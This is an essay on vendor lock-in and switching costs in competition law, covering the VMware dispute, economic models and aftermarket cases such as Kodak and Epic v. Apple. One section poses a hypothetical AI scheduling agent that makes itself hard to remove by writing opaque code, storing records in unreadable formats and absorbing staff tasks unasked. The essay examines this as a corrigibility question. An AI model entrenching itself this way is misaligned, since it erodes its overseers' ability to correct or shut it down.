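# Vendor lock-in and switching costs in competition law, and whether its tests apply to an AI that is hard to remove

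## Switching costs, lock-in and AI systems that are hard to remove

Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, limits what powerful firms may do to their rivals and customers. One of its recurring problems is vendor lock-in, in which a customer wants to change supplier but stays because the change would cost too much. Courts and regulators have spent decades working out how to distinguish suppliers that earned this position from those that trapped their customers. Their answers may also help with the newer problem of AI systems that users have come to depend on too heavily to switch off.

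Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch government agency for roads and waterways, faced lock-in to conventional software in 2025. It manages tunnels, locks and bridges with software from VMware, an American company whose products split one physical server into many virtual ones. Broadcom, a chip and software company, bought VMware at the end of 2023 and moved its customers to subscriptions. According to Techzine's *Court orders VMware to provide support to Dutch ministry*, the change would have raised the agency's bill from €2.1 million to €4 million a year, more than its budget allowed. The agency decided to stop using VMware, which it expected to take two to three years. Broadcom would provide support only until July 2025 and refused to hand over the source code, which the agency needed to arrange its own support. The District Court of The Hague ordered Broadcom and VMware to provide up to two years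 of exit support, with a penalty of €250,000 for each day they failed to comply.

Such a move normally takes two or three years. TechSpot reports that the research firm Gartner estimated that moving 2,000 or more virtual servers off VMware could take 18 to 48 months. A food manufacturer told TechSpot that its biggest obstacle was a shortage of its own staff to do the work. The supermarket chain Tesco, which has more resources, is moving 40,000 servers by the end of 2027 while suing Broadcom for over £100 million, according to The Next Web's *Tesco is migrating 40,000 servers off VMware and suing Broadcom*.

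Customers may also stay because the alternatives are much worse. *VMware Price Hike Fears Are 'Settling Down' In AI Era* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Justin Giardina, chief technology officer of a VMware partner, who says that customers who run to a rival end up with a fifth of the features. Giardina's company sells VMware services, so one would expect him to say this, but the point is fair. A product that is much better than every alternative is also hard to leave, and hardly anyone would want the law to punish its supplier for that.

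The court in The Hague did not have to decide in general when such dependence is illegitimate, because it was ruling on the duty of care that Broadcom owed to one customer, not on competition law.

### What a switching cost is

A switching cost is whatever a customer loses in money, time, data, skill or risk by moving from one supplier to another. Time is often the largest part, as Edlin and Harris (2013), in *The Role of Switching Costs in Antitrust Analysis*, point out for anyone who changes operating system or office software. (Google paid for their research, and they argue that Google's search engine should worry regulators less than Windows did. Their account of switching costs is useful either way.)

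Lock-in is the state of a customer whose switching cost exceeds the gain from moving to a better alternative. Write A for what the present supplier is worth to the customer after paying for it, B for what the best alternative would be worth, and S for the switching cost. Then lock-in means:

0 < B − A < S

Suppose a rival's software would be worth €300,000 more to a company over five years, but switching would cost €500,000. The company stays with its current supplier, although it would have chosen the rival if it were buying for the first time. The supplier could also make the deal up to €200,000 worse before switching became worthwhile. A supplier's power over its customers comes from this margin.

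If the left half of the inequality fails, so that B is no greater than A, the customer has no reason to leave, and a high switching cost does it no harm for now. Giardina believes roughly this about most VMware customers. But B depends partly on whether anyone has built a good alternative. The economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer, in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), conclude that switching costs can encourage small-scale entry but discourage sellers from trying to win one another's existing customers, and so discourage more aggressive entry. Lock-in may therefore be the reason a market has no better alternative.

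### The kinds of switching cost

There is no standard list of switching costs. Edlin and Harris use seven categories, some of which matter more to shoppers than to software users. Most switching costs fall into five broad kinds.

Contractual costs come from the terms a customer has signed. A mobile carrier sells a phone below cost, and in return the buyer accepts a fixed term with a penalty for leaving early.

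Technical costs arise when products work only with certain other products. A program written for Windows will not run on a Mac unless somebody rewrites it, so a user who changes operating system also loses programs. Interoperability, the ability of products from different suppliers to exchange information and work together, makes switching easier. For example, a Sony television works with a Toshiba disc player and a Bose speaker. Technical costs also tie owners of durable goods to a particular aftermarket, the market for parts, service or add-ons used with a product the customer already owns. Printer ink cartridges are the usual example.

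Data can also make switching harder. Someone who leaves a social network may have to lose years of contacts and personal information or move them by hand. The difficulty this adds depends on data portability, the ability to take one's data to another supplier in a usable form.

Learning costs are the value that customers' skills lose when they switch products. They are common in business software. Edlin and Harris observe that these costs can be high even when the new program is easier for a beginner, because the customer already knows how to use the old one.

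Psychological costs consist of habit and fear, and they are the hardest to measure. People tend to overestimate the risk that switching banks will go wrong. They also cannot tell whether another bank is better until they switch, so even very unhappy customers may never try. Edlin and Harris call this the fatalism effect. Habit also affects experts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) list customer inertia among the barriers to competition and cite a case about doctors' prescribing habits.

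The argument about Google looks weakest on psychological costs. Edlin and Harris call the cost of changing search engine trivial because a user can easily change the default setting. Most people may still never do so, even if it takes only a few clicks. The European Commission now counts behavioural biases among the impediments to switching, relying on a 2022 judgment of the EU's General Court about Google's Android system.

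These costs also compound. Uncertainty about a rival's quality hardly matters when the customer can easily try it and come back, but it may be enough to prevent a switch when trying the rival means a two-year migration.

### Inherent and engineered costs

Switching costs are inherent if they come with any change of supplier, and engineered if they exist because the supplier added them or declined to remove them. The weeks staff need to learn any new accounting system are an inherent cost. If the old supplier deletes the export function the month before a large customer's contract runs out, the extra work is an engineered cost.

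Edlin and Harris make nearly the same distinction with the term "strategic" costs, which they define by the supplier's purpose. A cost is strategic if the firm makes a choice designed to create it or to raise it above its inherent level. Their main example is Microsoft in the 1990s, which among other things made a version of the programming language Java that tied programs to Windows, and let developers believe that it did not. The broader definition also covers omissions, because it includes costs the supplier "declined to remove". Broadcom, for example, created no new switching costs for Rijkswaterstaat, but refused to help the agency overcome the existing ones. Whether a firm must ever help its customers leave is a much harder question than whether it may obstruct them. People who agree on how to treat a firm that deleted an export function can still disagree about a firm that never wrote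 one.

Björkroth (2014), in *Loyal or Locked-In*, argues that economists have mostly treated switching costs as a single category, whereas for competition law their source may decide whether a market in which few customers switch needs a remedy. The customer bears the cost either way, but if customers stay because retraining is tedious, a regulator has nobody to blame and perhaps nothing to fix. Klemperer, whom Edlin and Harris quote, reaches a similar view from a policy perspective, that markets in which firms have chosen incompatibility deserve a closer look than markets in which it was inevitable.

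Engineered switching costs can be legitimate, though. Plenty of people gladly accept the carrier's early-exit penalty in exchange for a cheap phone. Apple's devices work smoothly together partly because Apple controls how they fit, and the same control makes it harder to leave for Android. Inherent costs can also do harm, since a supplier that did nothing to create them can still raise its prices once it notices that its customers are stuck. An investigator can use the distinction to decide where to look first, but cannot settle a case with it alone.

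### The law in outline

The main rule in the European Union is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position. In the United States it is section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids firms from monopolizing a market or attempting to. Most rules under both laws apply only to a firm with enough market power to act largely independently of rivals and customers. Europeans call this dominance, and Americans call it monopoly power.

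Holding such power is lawful. The Commission writes that Article 102 does not stop a firm from becoming dominant through its own skills and abilities. ACM, the Dutch competition authority, explains that a software supplier may be dominant because technical integrations, contractual limits or high switching costs make it difficult for buyers to leave, but that it breaks the law only if it abuses that position. Switching costs therefore help to show that a firm has power. But dominance depends on the firm's position in the market as a whole, so one customer in Rijkswaterstaat's position does not prove it.

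The Commission's guidelines, adopted in September 2026, set out the inquiry in three steps. They give the Commission's reading of the case law and do not bind the courts.

1. Is the firm dominant in the relevant market?
2. Does its conduct distort competition? Lawyers ask here whether the firm has kept to competition on the merits, meaning that it wins customers through price, quality, choice or innovation. They sometimes imagine an equally efficient competitor, a hypothetical rival as good as the dominant firm, and ask whether the conduct would exclude even that rival.
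3. Does the firm have an objective justification? This is a defence that the conduct was necessary, or brought benefits that outweigh its harm to competition. The firm must prove it.

Abuse can be exclusionary or exploitative. Exclusionary conduct harms competition by keeping rivals out or weak. Exploitative conduct harms customers directly, for example through unfair prices or terms. A supplier that blocks data export can do both, because it keeps customers from moving to rivals and can then charge them more. Article 102 covers both kinds of abuse, but American courts do not treat a high price as an offence in itself. A customer whose only complaint is that the bill has doubled therefore has a possible case under Article 102 but almost none under section 2.

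Even in Europe such a case is hard to win. ACM, the Dutch competition authority, carried out a dawn raid on a large international software company that it suspected of charging dependent buyers too much or imposing unfair conditions on them. The investigation opened on 30 September 2025 and closed on 1 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets investigation into a software supplier*. ACM said it had serious indications of unreasonable prices and conditions, but not enough evidence to establish a violation.

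Article 102 and section 2 apply after the conduct has occurred, so somebody must prove what a particular firm did and what harm could follow. Newer laws set duties in advance. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes a list of duties on each gatekeeper, a large platform company designated by the Commission, and some of those duties concern letting users leave. Under Britain's own regime, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq about Microsoft's business software, the authority can impose requirements on a firm's conduct without proving that the conduct is abusive or even anti-competitive. Such rules are quicker to apply, but they omit the case-by-case inquiry into whether the customer was trapped or simply satisfied.

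### The question about AI

An overseer is the person or organisation with authority to correct, replace or switch off an AI system. For example, a freight company might hand its scheduling to an AI agent. Over two years, the agent rewrites the scheduling code in a way that no employee can follow, stores its records in a format that no other program can read, and takes over tasks until the people who used to do them have left. The managers, who are its overseers, can still switch it off, but doing so would keep the lorries off the road for a month, so they will tolerate many problems before they do.

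AI safety researchers call an AI system corrigible if it does not resist or undermine correction or shutdown by its overseers. A system that disabled its off switch, or lied to keep people from using it, would plainly not be corrigible. The freight agent has done neither, and it is less clear whether it has undermined shutdown. A blameless agent would have produced many of the same costs. Even a scheduler that is merely very good takes over work, and the company suffers when it is removed, so every useful system would fail a test based only on whether removal hurts.

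Competition law may offer better tests because courts applying it have had to condemn some kinds of dependence without condemning usefulness. Judges have had to separate the switching costs that come with any change from those that somebody added, and to decide what counts as a good reason for adding them and who has to prove it. The fit is far from perfect. Competition law protects rivalry in a market, while an overseer may be worried about a single system with no rival. It also matters who raised the switching costs. Sometimes it will be the system's maker, which answers to competition law like any other supplier. In the freight example, the system itself raised them through steps that no manager ordered, a situation that the legislators who wrote the Sherman Act in 1890 did not have in mind.

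## How switching costs give a supplier power over its customers

Suppliers can anticipate the power they will have over locked-in customers and compete for it in advance, so those customers do not always lose overall. For example, a bank that gives new customers a gift for opening an account expects to earn the money back later. Whether the customers end up worse off depends on how much of that later profit the bank had to give them at the start.

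### A model with two purchases

Farrell and Klemperer set out the simplest version of this argument in *Coordination and Lock-In*. Two identical firms sell the same product, which costs each of them c per unit to make. A single buyer needs one unit now and another later. Once the buyer has bought from one firm, moving to the other costs s. The model also assumes that:

- the firms cannot promise a later price when they make the first sale;
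- the firms think ahead to the second sale;
- money later is worth as much as money now;
- the buyer values each unit at more than c + s, and so never goes without.

The model is easiest to solve backwards, starting with the second purchase. Suppose the cost c is €100 and the switching cost s is €40. The rival is willing to sell at €100, but switching would cost the buyer another €40, so the current supplier can charge just under €140 and keep the buyer. In general, the later price rises to c + s.

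Whichever firm wins the first sale therefore makes a €40 profit on the second. If one firm offers the first unit at €90, the other can offer it at €80 and still make a profit over the two sales. The bidding stops at €60, where the loss on the first unit equals the profit on the second. In general, the first price falls to c − s. The buyer pays 60 + 140 = €200 in total, which is what the two units cost to make and what the buyer would have paid with no switching cost.

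Competition between farsighted firms gives even a shortsighted buyer the same deal. Either price would be misleading on its own. The first is well below cost, though no firm is trying to drive a rival out of business. The 40% markup on the second sale only makes up for the loss on the first, so neither firm makes a profit over the two sales.

### Costs added after the sale

Now suppose the supplier raises the switching cost to €70 after the first sale, perhaps by removing a data export function, and the buyer did not expect this. The buyer has already paid €60 for the first unit. Switching to the rival's €100 offer would now cost €170 in total, so the supplier can charge just under €170 for the second unit. The buyer pays about €230 for both units, and the extra €30 is profit for the supplier.

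| Switching cost | First price | Later price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €100 | €100 | €200 |
| €40, known beforehand | €60 | €140 | €200 |
| €70, known beforehand | €30 | €170 | €200 |
| €40, raised to €70 after the sale | €60 | €170 | €230 |

A €70 switching cost does not harm the buyer here if everyone knows about it from the start, because the firms bid the first price down to €30. It does harm the buyer if it arises only after that price is set, because the firms never competed for the profit it brings.

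A buyer who doesn't foresee the price increase is at risk when only one firm plans it. If both firms planned the same increase, each would bid down to €30 for the first sale, and even an uninformed buyer would be safe. If only one plans it, its rival bids €60, and the planning firm matches that bid and keeps the extra €30. A buyer who knew of the plan would refuse to pay that firm more than €30 for the first unit, so the buyer's knowledge affects the outcome here, although it made no difference in the original model. Farrell and Klemperer argue that protection against deception, and good information when customers make their first choice, can be key in markets like these.

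A change of owner can have a similar effect. Many VMware customers chose its software years before Broadcom bought the company, and the price they first paid is very unlikely to have included a discount for what Broadcom would charge later.

### When the first bargain falls short

The buyer breaks even in the model only because the winning firm passes on all its later profit at the start, which firms often cannot do. If the switching cost were €150, the firm would have to set a first price of minus €50, and many people would take the money and never come back. Firms may also spend the expected profit on advertising instead of a better deal. In that case switching costs make customers worse off without making the firms richer.

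Even when customers pay a fair total over time, the pattern of prices can be wasteful, because buyers who can choose how much to buy will buy too much while the product is cheap and too little once it is expensive. A supplier can also exploit locked-in customers by letting its service get worse. A contract that fixes the later price does not prevent this if the parties cannot specify the later quality precisely enough to enforce it.

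The gap between the two prices can be very large. In 2001 the UK's Office of Fair Trading examined NAPP, a drug company that charged hospitals less than a tenth of what it charged in the community market, where the follow-on sales took place. Farrell and Klemperer report that the regulator limited the community price to five times the hospital price and also set an absolute cap on it.

### Whether switching costs raise prices

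Many firms have to charge old and new customers the same price. A high price earns more from customers who are already locked in, while a low price attracts new ones who will be locked in later. In 2007 Farrell and Klemperer judged that the incentive to charge more is usually stronger, and that switching costs tend to raise prices. More recent work has made this less certain.

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, studied refrigerated orange juice and margarine, where the switching cost is mostly habit. They used records of what households in a large Midwestern city bought between 1993 and 1995, with 354 households for juice and 444 for margarine. A household that always buys Tropicana may simply like it, but temporary price cuts help to separate habit from taste. If a household switches to Minute Maid during a sale and keeps buying it after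 the price goes back up, habit is probably the reason.

Switching costs averaged 19% of the price for juice and 13% for margarine, although for one household in twenty they were about 60% or more. Dubé and colleagues then simulated how firms that plan ahead would set prices for these customers. Prices were lower than in the same market without switching costs, by as much as 18% in the 2009 published version of *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* A rival has good reason to cut its price to win a customer who will then stay, and the current supplier cuts its own price to keep that customer. However, in one form of the 2006 model, tripling the estimated switching costs raised juice prices above the level without them, though in another form even quadrupling them did not.

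These lower prices come from a simulation, because nobody can observe a juice market in which people have no habits. Juice buyers' switching costs are also far smaller than those of a company that needs two years to replace its software.

Rhodes (2014), in *Re-examining the effects of switching costs*, worked out mathematically when prices should fall. Two firms compete indefinitely for customers who each buy twice and whose tastes change in between, so that some of them switch. Rhodes sets the price without switching costs at 1. In the long run, switching costs push the price below 1 if and only if

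δf > δ*, where δ* lies between δc·s/2 and 3δc·s/5.

Here δf and δc are the weights that firms and customers give to the next period relative to the present one, and both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the cost of switching is half the normal price (s = 0.5) and customers value a euro in the next period at 90 cents. Then δ* is between 0.225 and 0.27, so prices fall as long as firms value a euro of future profit at 27 cents or more, as nearly any solvent firm does.

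The condition is easy to meet because firms gain more from lock-in than customers lose. A firm that locks in a customer gains the whole price of the next sale, while the customer loses only the difference between that price and the rival's. Firms therefore try harder to lock customers in, by cutting prices, than customers try to avoid it.

For competition law, the exceptions to Rhodes's result may matter more than the result itself. It covers switching costs up to about 60% of the price. When switching costs are so high that nobody switches, firms cannot win one another's customers, and earlier models of that case found higher prices. The result also describes a market that two firms have come to share equally. Before then, the larger firm may charge up to a third more than the smaller one, and the average price can be higher than it would be without switching costs. Fabra and García find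 in *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs* that higher switching costs also slow the move towards equal shares. A dominant firm by definition does not share its market equally with a rival, so the rules on dominance deal mostly with unequal markets, where switching costs can raise the average price.

In Rhodes's model, switching costs always hurt customers making their second purchase, even when prices fall, because the price never falls enough to make up for the cost of moving or for staying with a product they no longer prefer.

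The evidence from telephones, unlike the evidence on juice, suggests that switching costs raise prices. In *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, Viard studied what happened after American businesses became able to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone company. AT&T and MCI cut their prices, especially on large contracts, where customers had probably been more firmly locked in. Rhodes cites a fall of 14% from this work and suggests that switching costs had been unusually high, since a business that changed its number had to tell every potential customer. The two findings are compatible if small switching costs lower prices and very large ones raise them. The switching costs of business software seem much closer to those of toll-free numbers than to those of margarine.

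### Why firms choose incompatibility

In the models so far, the switching cost is a given, but firms often choose it. Ideally, a firm wants customers to be able to switch to its product easily but find it hard to switch away. Farrell and Klemperer describe how Gillette and its rivals each tried to make blades that fitted the others' razors, and razors that took only their own blades.

Incompatibility also keeps out new competitors. Suppose that half the customers in a market would lose €40 by switching and the other half are new. An entrant that needs nearly all of them, and cannot tell them apart, has to charge everyone €40 less than the established firm. The new customers have no switching cost, so the entrant gives them a discount they did not need. It may fail even though society would gain from its arrival. Compatibility also makes entry easier because a newcomer can offer one part of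 a system without building the rest.

Firms sometimes prefer compatibility, and it does not always benefit customers. In a system with two parts, firm A might make the first part for €10 and the second for €30, while firm B has the opposite costs. If the parts work together, A sells the first at just under €30, because B cannot make it for less than €30, and B does the same with the second. The customer pays about €60. If the parts are incompatible, each firm has to sell a whole system, which costs €40 to make, and competition brings the price down to that cost. This result depends on there being only two firms. With several makers of each part, compatibility may well be cheaper for the customer.

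Some suppliers license a second manufacturer to compete with them, so that customers who fear later price rises will be willing to buy.

Still, a firm that chooses incompatibility considers its own profit and has little reason to consider what its customers lose when they switch, or what they would have gained from a competitor that stayed out of the market. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms "probably seek incompatibility too often". They recommend a close look at chosen incompatibility when the firm has market power and compatibility would have cost it no more, which excludes a firm whose product works better because it is closed.

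### When a whole group is stuck

A product has network effects if each new user makes it more valuable to the others and gives more people a reason to adopt it. The telephone is the classic case. The effect can also be indirect, as when a computer with many users attracts programmers, whose programs attract more users.

Network effects can lock in a group even when each member could switch with little effort. Suppose 1,000 people use a messaging service, and each would gain €50 if they all moved to a better one. Anyone who moves alone loses €200, because there is nobody to talk to on the new service. So they all stay, even if installing it takes a minute. Farrell and Klemperer call this a collective switching cost, and asking each user how hard it would be to leave will not reveal it.

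The QWERTY keyboard illustrates how strong such effects can be. The economist Paul David argued that the layout won through small historical accidents and survives although other layouts are better. Others dispute that it is much worse. Farrell and Klemperer point out that new typists learn QWERTY even though they have nothing to unlearn. If typing takes up a fifth of their working time and QWERTY makes them 5% slower, using the same keyboard as everyone else must be worth at least 1% of their earnings.

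In the two-period model, the customers who pay the high price later are the same ones who received the discount earlier. Network effects also undermine this reassuring result. The owner of a new network needs early users and gives them the discount, while people who join an established network pay the high price without ever having received it.

Some firms have used this power deliberately. In the early American telephone market, the dominant Bell system refused to connect its network with those of small independent companies, so some customers paid for two telephones.

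Network effects may also explain part of the conflict between the juice and telephone results. Chen (2011), in *How do Switching Costs Affect Market Concentration and Prices in Network Industries?*, simulated markets with both network effects and switching costs. Switching costs lowered prices when network effects were modest and customers could reasonably choose to buy from neither firm, and raised prices otherwise. Orange juice is closer to the first case than phone service is, because people can more easily go without it and do not much care which brand their friends drink.

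### Lock-in as evidence

Even if a court finds that customers are locked in, it still has to establish whether they were harmed. A lower initial price may have compensated them in advance. A high price for repairs may offset a low price for the machine, and a below-cost introductory offer may be ordinary competition for a customer's later purchases. The fact that customers rarely switch also proves little, since the threat of leaving can hold prices down even if nobody leaves.

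Lock-in can still be a reason to examine a market more closely. In 2001 the UK Competition Commission blocked a merger between the banks Lloyds TSB and Abbey National, although Abbey National had only 5% of the market for personal banking. Switching costs, together with economies of scale, made it very hard for new banks to enter, and small banks tend to compete more aggressively than large ones where customers are reluctant to move. Losing a small bank would therefore have reduced competition more than its market share suggested.

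The effect of a remedy also depends on the source and timing of the switching cost. Suppose a supplier sold its first unit for €60 because it expected to charge €140 later. If a regulator abolishes the whole switching cost after the first sale, the later price falls to €100, and the supplier loses the €40 it had already given the buyer through the low first price. Farrell and Klemperer note that people may object to this as expropriation, though they doubt that fear of it would do much economic damage. The objection does not apply if the regulator reverses only a later increase in the switching cost from €40 to €70. The later price then returns to €140 and the total to €200, so the supplier loses only the €30 it never had to compete for.

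## When a locked-in customer counts as dependent in law

Shops sell a dozen brands of printer, but people who already own one usually have to buy ink from its maker. The maker competes hard for new customers but very little for existing ones. A firm can be dominant or have monopoly power only in a particular market, so courts have to decide whether the existing customers can count as a market of their own. If they always did, nearly every maker of durable equipment would be a monopolist, but a rule that they never count would let a firm with a fifth of the equipment market treat customers as it likes once they have paid.

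### The Kodak case

The US Supreme Court took up this problem in 1992, in *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services*. Kodak made high-volume photocopiers and micrographic equipment, which stores documents on microfilm. In the early 1980s independent companies began to repair these machines, often for much less than Kodak charged, and some customers thought they did better work. In 1985 and 1986 Kodak limited parts sales to owners who used its repair service or repaired their own machines. It also pressed owners and parts distributors not to supply the independents. Many independents went out of business, and their customers had to turn to Kodak.

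Eighteen of the independents sued Kodak in 1987. They argued that it had illegally tied its service to its parts, by making customers buy the service to get the parts, and had monopolized the service market. According to *Market Power in Antitrust* (Klein 1993), Kodak had 23% of the high-volume copier market and less than 20% of the micrographic equipment market, but it controlled essentially all the parts for its own machines.

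Kodak replied that competition in equipment prevented it from having any real power over parts, because buyers would choose another company's copier if it overcharged for parts or repairs. The independents had conceded in the lower courts that Kodak had no market power in equipment. The trial judge accepted Kodak's argument and ruled in its favour without a trial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that ruling, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal six to three.

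The majority accepted that Kodak would lose some equipment sales if it raised its service prices, but wanted to know how many. Kodak had apparently raised those prices without losing many sales, and the justices gave two reasons why this might happen.

One reason was the cost of information. To compare copiers properly, a buyer has to estimate what each machine will cost over its whole life, including repairs that may be years away. Lawyers call this lifecycle pricing. A large company may make this estimate, but many buyers will not, and a seller that can tell the two groups apart can offer a better deal only to those who do. The other reason was switching costs. Owners had paid a great deal for machines with little resale value and had trained their staff to use them, so they would accept some increase in repair prices before buying another brand.

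Whether a firm profits from exploiting locked-in customers depends largely on how many it has for each new customer. Suppose a copier maker has 1,000 existing customers and raises the yearly service bill by €3,000. Replacing a copier would cost more than that, so they all pay, and the maker collects an extra €3 million a year. But suppose the increase also drives away half of its new buyers, each of whom would have brought in €20,000 of profit. If it would otherwise have had 100 new buyers a year, it loses €1 million and is still €2 million better off. If it would have had 500, it loses €5 million, which is more than it gains, so competition in equipment protects the existing customers, as Kodak said it would.

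The Supreme Court held only that Kodak's theory could not end the case without an examination of the facts, and did not decide whether Kodak had broken the law. A jury found against Kodak in 1995, and the Ninth Circuit upheld most of the verdict two years later.

Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that if buyers compare the price of a machine and its repairs together, a firm without market power in equipment can charge more for repairs only by charging less for the machine. He accepted that a firm may have leverage over customers who have already bought, but he considered this a feature of many ordinary commercial relationships, not market power. He warned that the ruling could release "a torrent of litigation".

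Klein, an economist who had helped develop the theory of such "hold-ups", thought both sides were wrong. He argued that real buyers are never fully informed, so a court that treats ignorance as a market imperfection will find one in every market. But buyers generally know that a large purchase will leave them exposed, and they can protect themselves by choosing a seller with a reputation to lose or asking for a clause that entitles them to the same prices as new customers. The seller can also cut the equipment price by the amount of the switching cost, as in Farrell and Klemperer's two-purchase model. Klein concluded that hold-ups are a problem for contract law. He also doubted that one had occurred at Kodak, and thought the company was more likely using repairs to charge some kinds of customer more than others.

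Klein's argument works best when buyers can foresee the risk. Someone who bought a Kodak copier in 1983, when independent repairers could get parts, had little reason to ask for a discount to cover a restriction that Kodak introduced two years later.

### What buyers knew when they bought

Later courts mostly confined Kodak to surprises of this kind. Faegre Drinker's *The Fall of the Kodak Aftermarket Doctrine* (2004) described the ruling as "dying a slow death in the lower courts". In *Newcal v. Ikon* (2008), the Ninth Circuit said that Kodak's customers had not knowingly given Kodak the exclusive right to repair their machines. It contrasted them with people who had bought health insurance knowing that some hospitals would cost them more. The law presumes that customers choose such limits knowingly, and the plaintiff has to rebut that presumption.

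The current American test comes from *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2023. Epic, the maker of the video game Fortnite, objected that iPhone users could get apps only from Apple's App Store and that Apple took a 30% commission. Apple had only about 15% of the world smartphone market, so Epic argued that the distribution of iPhone apps was an aftermarket of its own. The court held that a plaintiff who wants to define an aftermarket around a single brand must show that:

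1. buyers do not generally know of the restriction when they make the first purchase;
2. significant information costs prevent them from working out the lifecycle price accurately;
3. switching costs, in money or otherwise, are significant;
4. the ordinary rules of market definition, which ask what customers would treat as a substitute, do not undermine the proposed market.

Epic failed on the first requirement. One way to meet it is to show that the firm changed its policy after the sale. Epic pointed to an early statement by Steve Jobs that Apple did not intend to make money from the App Store, but the trial judge read it as a forecast, not a promise. Apple had kept the same general rules since the store's early days, and Epic produced no evidence that iPhone buyers were unaware of them. The court therefore did not need to decide whether switching from the iPhone was expensive.

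The trial judge had also found that Apple's commission was higher than a competitive market would allow and that the store's operating margin was 75%. So even a very profitable restriction will not create a single-brand aftermarket if buyers generally know about it. Epic's case continued in a broader market for mobile-game transactions. Apple had more than half of sales in that market, but Epic lost for other reasons.

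The first requirement fits the two-purchase model fairly well. It excludes the €40 switching cost, which everyone knew about beforehand, but allows a challenge to the increase to €70 after the sale. Customers who bought VMware licences before Broadcom moved them to subscriptions could probably meet it, because they could not have known of a restriction that did not yet exist. But firms do not always lower the first price to reflect the profit they expect later, so a buyer who knew all about the App Store may never have received a discount for it. The American Antitrust Institute, in *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space*, criticised the ruling for keeping a high bar.

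In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided that plaintiffs need not meet this requirement when the firm already has power in the first market. Intuitive Surgical makes the da Vinci surgical robot and, according to the plaintiff's expert, had more than 99% of the American market for robots of its kind. The robot's instruments contain a counter that disables them after a set number of uses, typically ten. Another company learned to reset the counter and found no loss of performance in a sample it tested through 29 uses. Surgical Instrument Service sold the refurbished instruments for 40% less than new ones. Intuitive then warned hospitals that it might stop servicing their robots, and all of those hospitals stopped using Surgical Instrument Service.

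The trial judge said the repair company had to prove all four Epic requirements, which it admitted it could not do. In *Surgical Instrument Service Company, Inc. v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, Judge Koh (2026) explained that this was a mistake because the requirements help a court decide whether competition for the first purchase protects customers later, and here there was almost no such competition. A hospital might know exactly how Intuitive restricts repairs and still have no other robot to buy. Even Scalia's dissent had accepted that a firm with an equipment monopoly may not use it to capture the aftermarket.

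### The European conditions

The European Commission starts from the same question but makes it harder for the firm to benefit from competition in the first market. Paragraph 39 of its September 2026 guidelines deals with products that fit only one brand, such as a printer's own ink. Competition in the first market rules out dominance in the aftermarket only if all four of these conditions hold:

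1. Customers can make an informed choice between suppliers in the first market, taking the lifecycle price into account.
2. They are likely to do so.
3. If the firm exploited its aftermarket customers, for example through a large price increase, enough customers would change what they buy in the first market.
4. They would do so within a reasonable time.

Suppose a company has 20% of the market for label printers, and its printers take only its own ink. A printer costs €2,000, lasts ten years and uses €1,500 of ink a year, so its lifecycle price is €17,000. The company publishes its ink prices and how many labels each cartridge prints, so customers can calculate the total and the first condition holds. A factory buying fifty printers will probably calculate it, but a bakery buying one may look only at the €2,000. If most sales are to bakeries, the second condition fails.

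Suppose that most sales are to large factories and the company raises its ink prices by 20%. Over ten years this adds €3,000 to the cost of owning each printer, which is more than its purchase price. Many buyers of new printers may well choose another brand, which helps meet the third condition. But if owners keep their printers for the full ten years, only about one in ten chooses a new printer in any given year. The other nine keep paying the higher ink prices, so the fourth condition would probably not be met. It would be much easier to meet if the printers lasted three years.

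If a condition is not met, the Commission would still need to examine the ink market in the usual way, looking at market shares and how hard it is for rivals to enter, before finding the company dominant. If other manufacturers made compatible cartridges and held most of the sales, the printer company would probably not be dominant, even though its customers rarely changed printers.

The conditions come from a dispute about ink, in which an association of independent cartridge makers complained to the Commission about the printer companies HP, Lexmark, Canon and Epson. The Commission rejected the complaint in 2009, largely because competition between printers seemed strong enough to protect ink buyers. The EU courts upheld its decision in 2011 and 2013.

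Epic lost because it had no evidence that iPhone buyers were unaware of Apple's restrictions. Under the European conditions, a lack of evidence that buyers had made an informed choice would count against Apple instead. Customers must also be likely to act on what they know about a restriction, and quickly enough to matter.

In September 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into SAP, a German company whose software many large firms use to run their finances and supply chains. It was concerned that SAP restricted competition in the aftermarket for maintenance and support of software that customers run on their own computers. SAP settled the case in July 2026. CBINEWS reports in *SAP让步终结欧盟反垄断调查* (2026) that SAP agreed to drop the fee it charged customers who came back after a period without its support, and to reduce the back payments it asked of them. The commitments apply worldwide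 for ten years. Because the case settled, the Commission never had to prove that SAP was dominant.

### Dependence without dominance

A company can be in serious trouble even if its supplier is not dominant in any market. Several countries have laws for this situation, based on the relationship between the two businesses rather than on the market as a whole. Most depend on whether the weaker business has a reasonable alternative.

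| Country | When a business is dependent | Whether competition must also be at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 20 of the competition act | It has no sufficient and reasonable way to switch to other firms, and there is a clear imbalance of power | No separate proof |
| France | It cannot replace its partner on comparable technical and economic terms | Yes |
| Italy | Its partner can impose an excessive imbalance of rights and duties; courts consider whether satisfactory alternatives really exist | Only if the competition authority brings the case |
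| Belgium | It has no reasonably equivalent alternative within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, so its partner can impose terms it could not get in a normal market | Yes |
| Japan | Losing its partner would harm it so much that it has to accept very unfavourable terms | Yes, though the authority can infer this from how severe or widespread the harm is |

Like Article 102, all these laws forbid only the abuse of a strong position, not the position itself.

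The German test is sometimes called relative market power, because a firm can have such power over one business but not another. In 1975 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied an earlier version of the rule to Rossignol, a ski maker that was far from dominant. Although sports shops could buy plenty of other skis, the court held that a shop could depend on Rossignol because customers expected a good sports shop to stock the brand. An alternative is reasonable only if a business that uses it can still compete. Since 2021 section 20 has protected large businesses as well as small ones, and has recognised that a business may depend on data that another firm controls.

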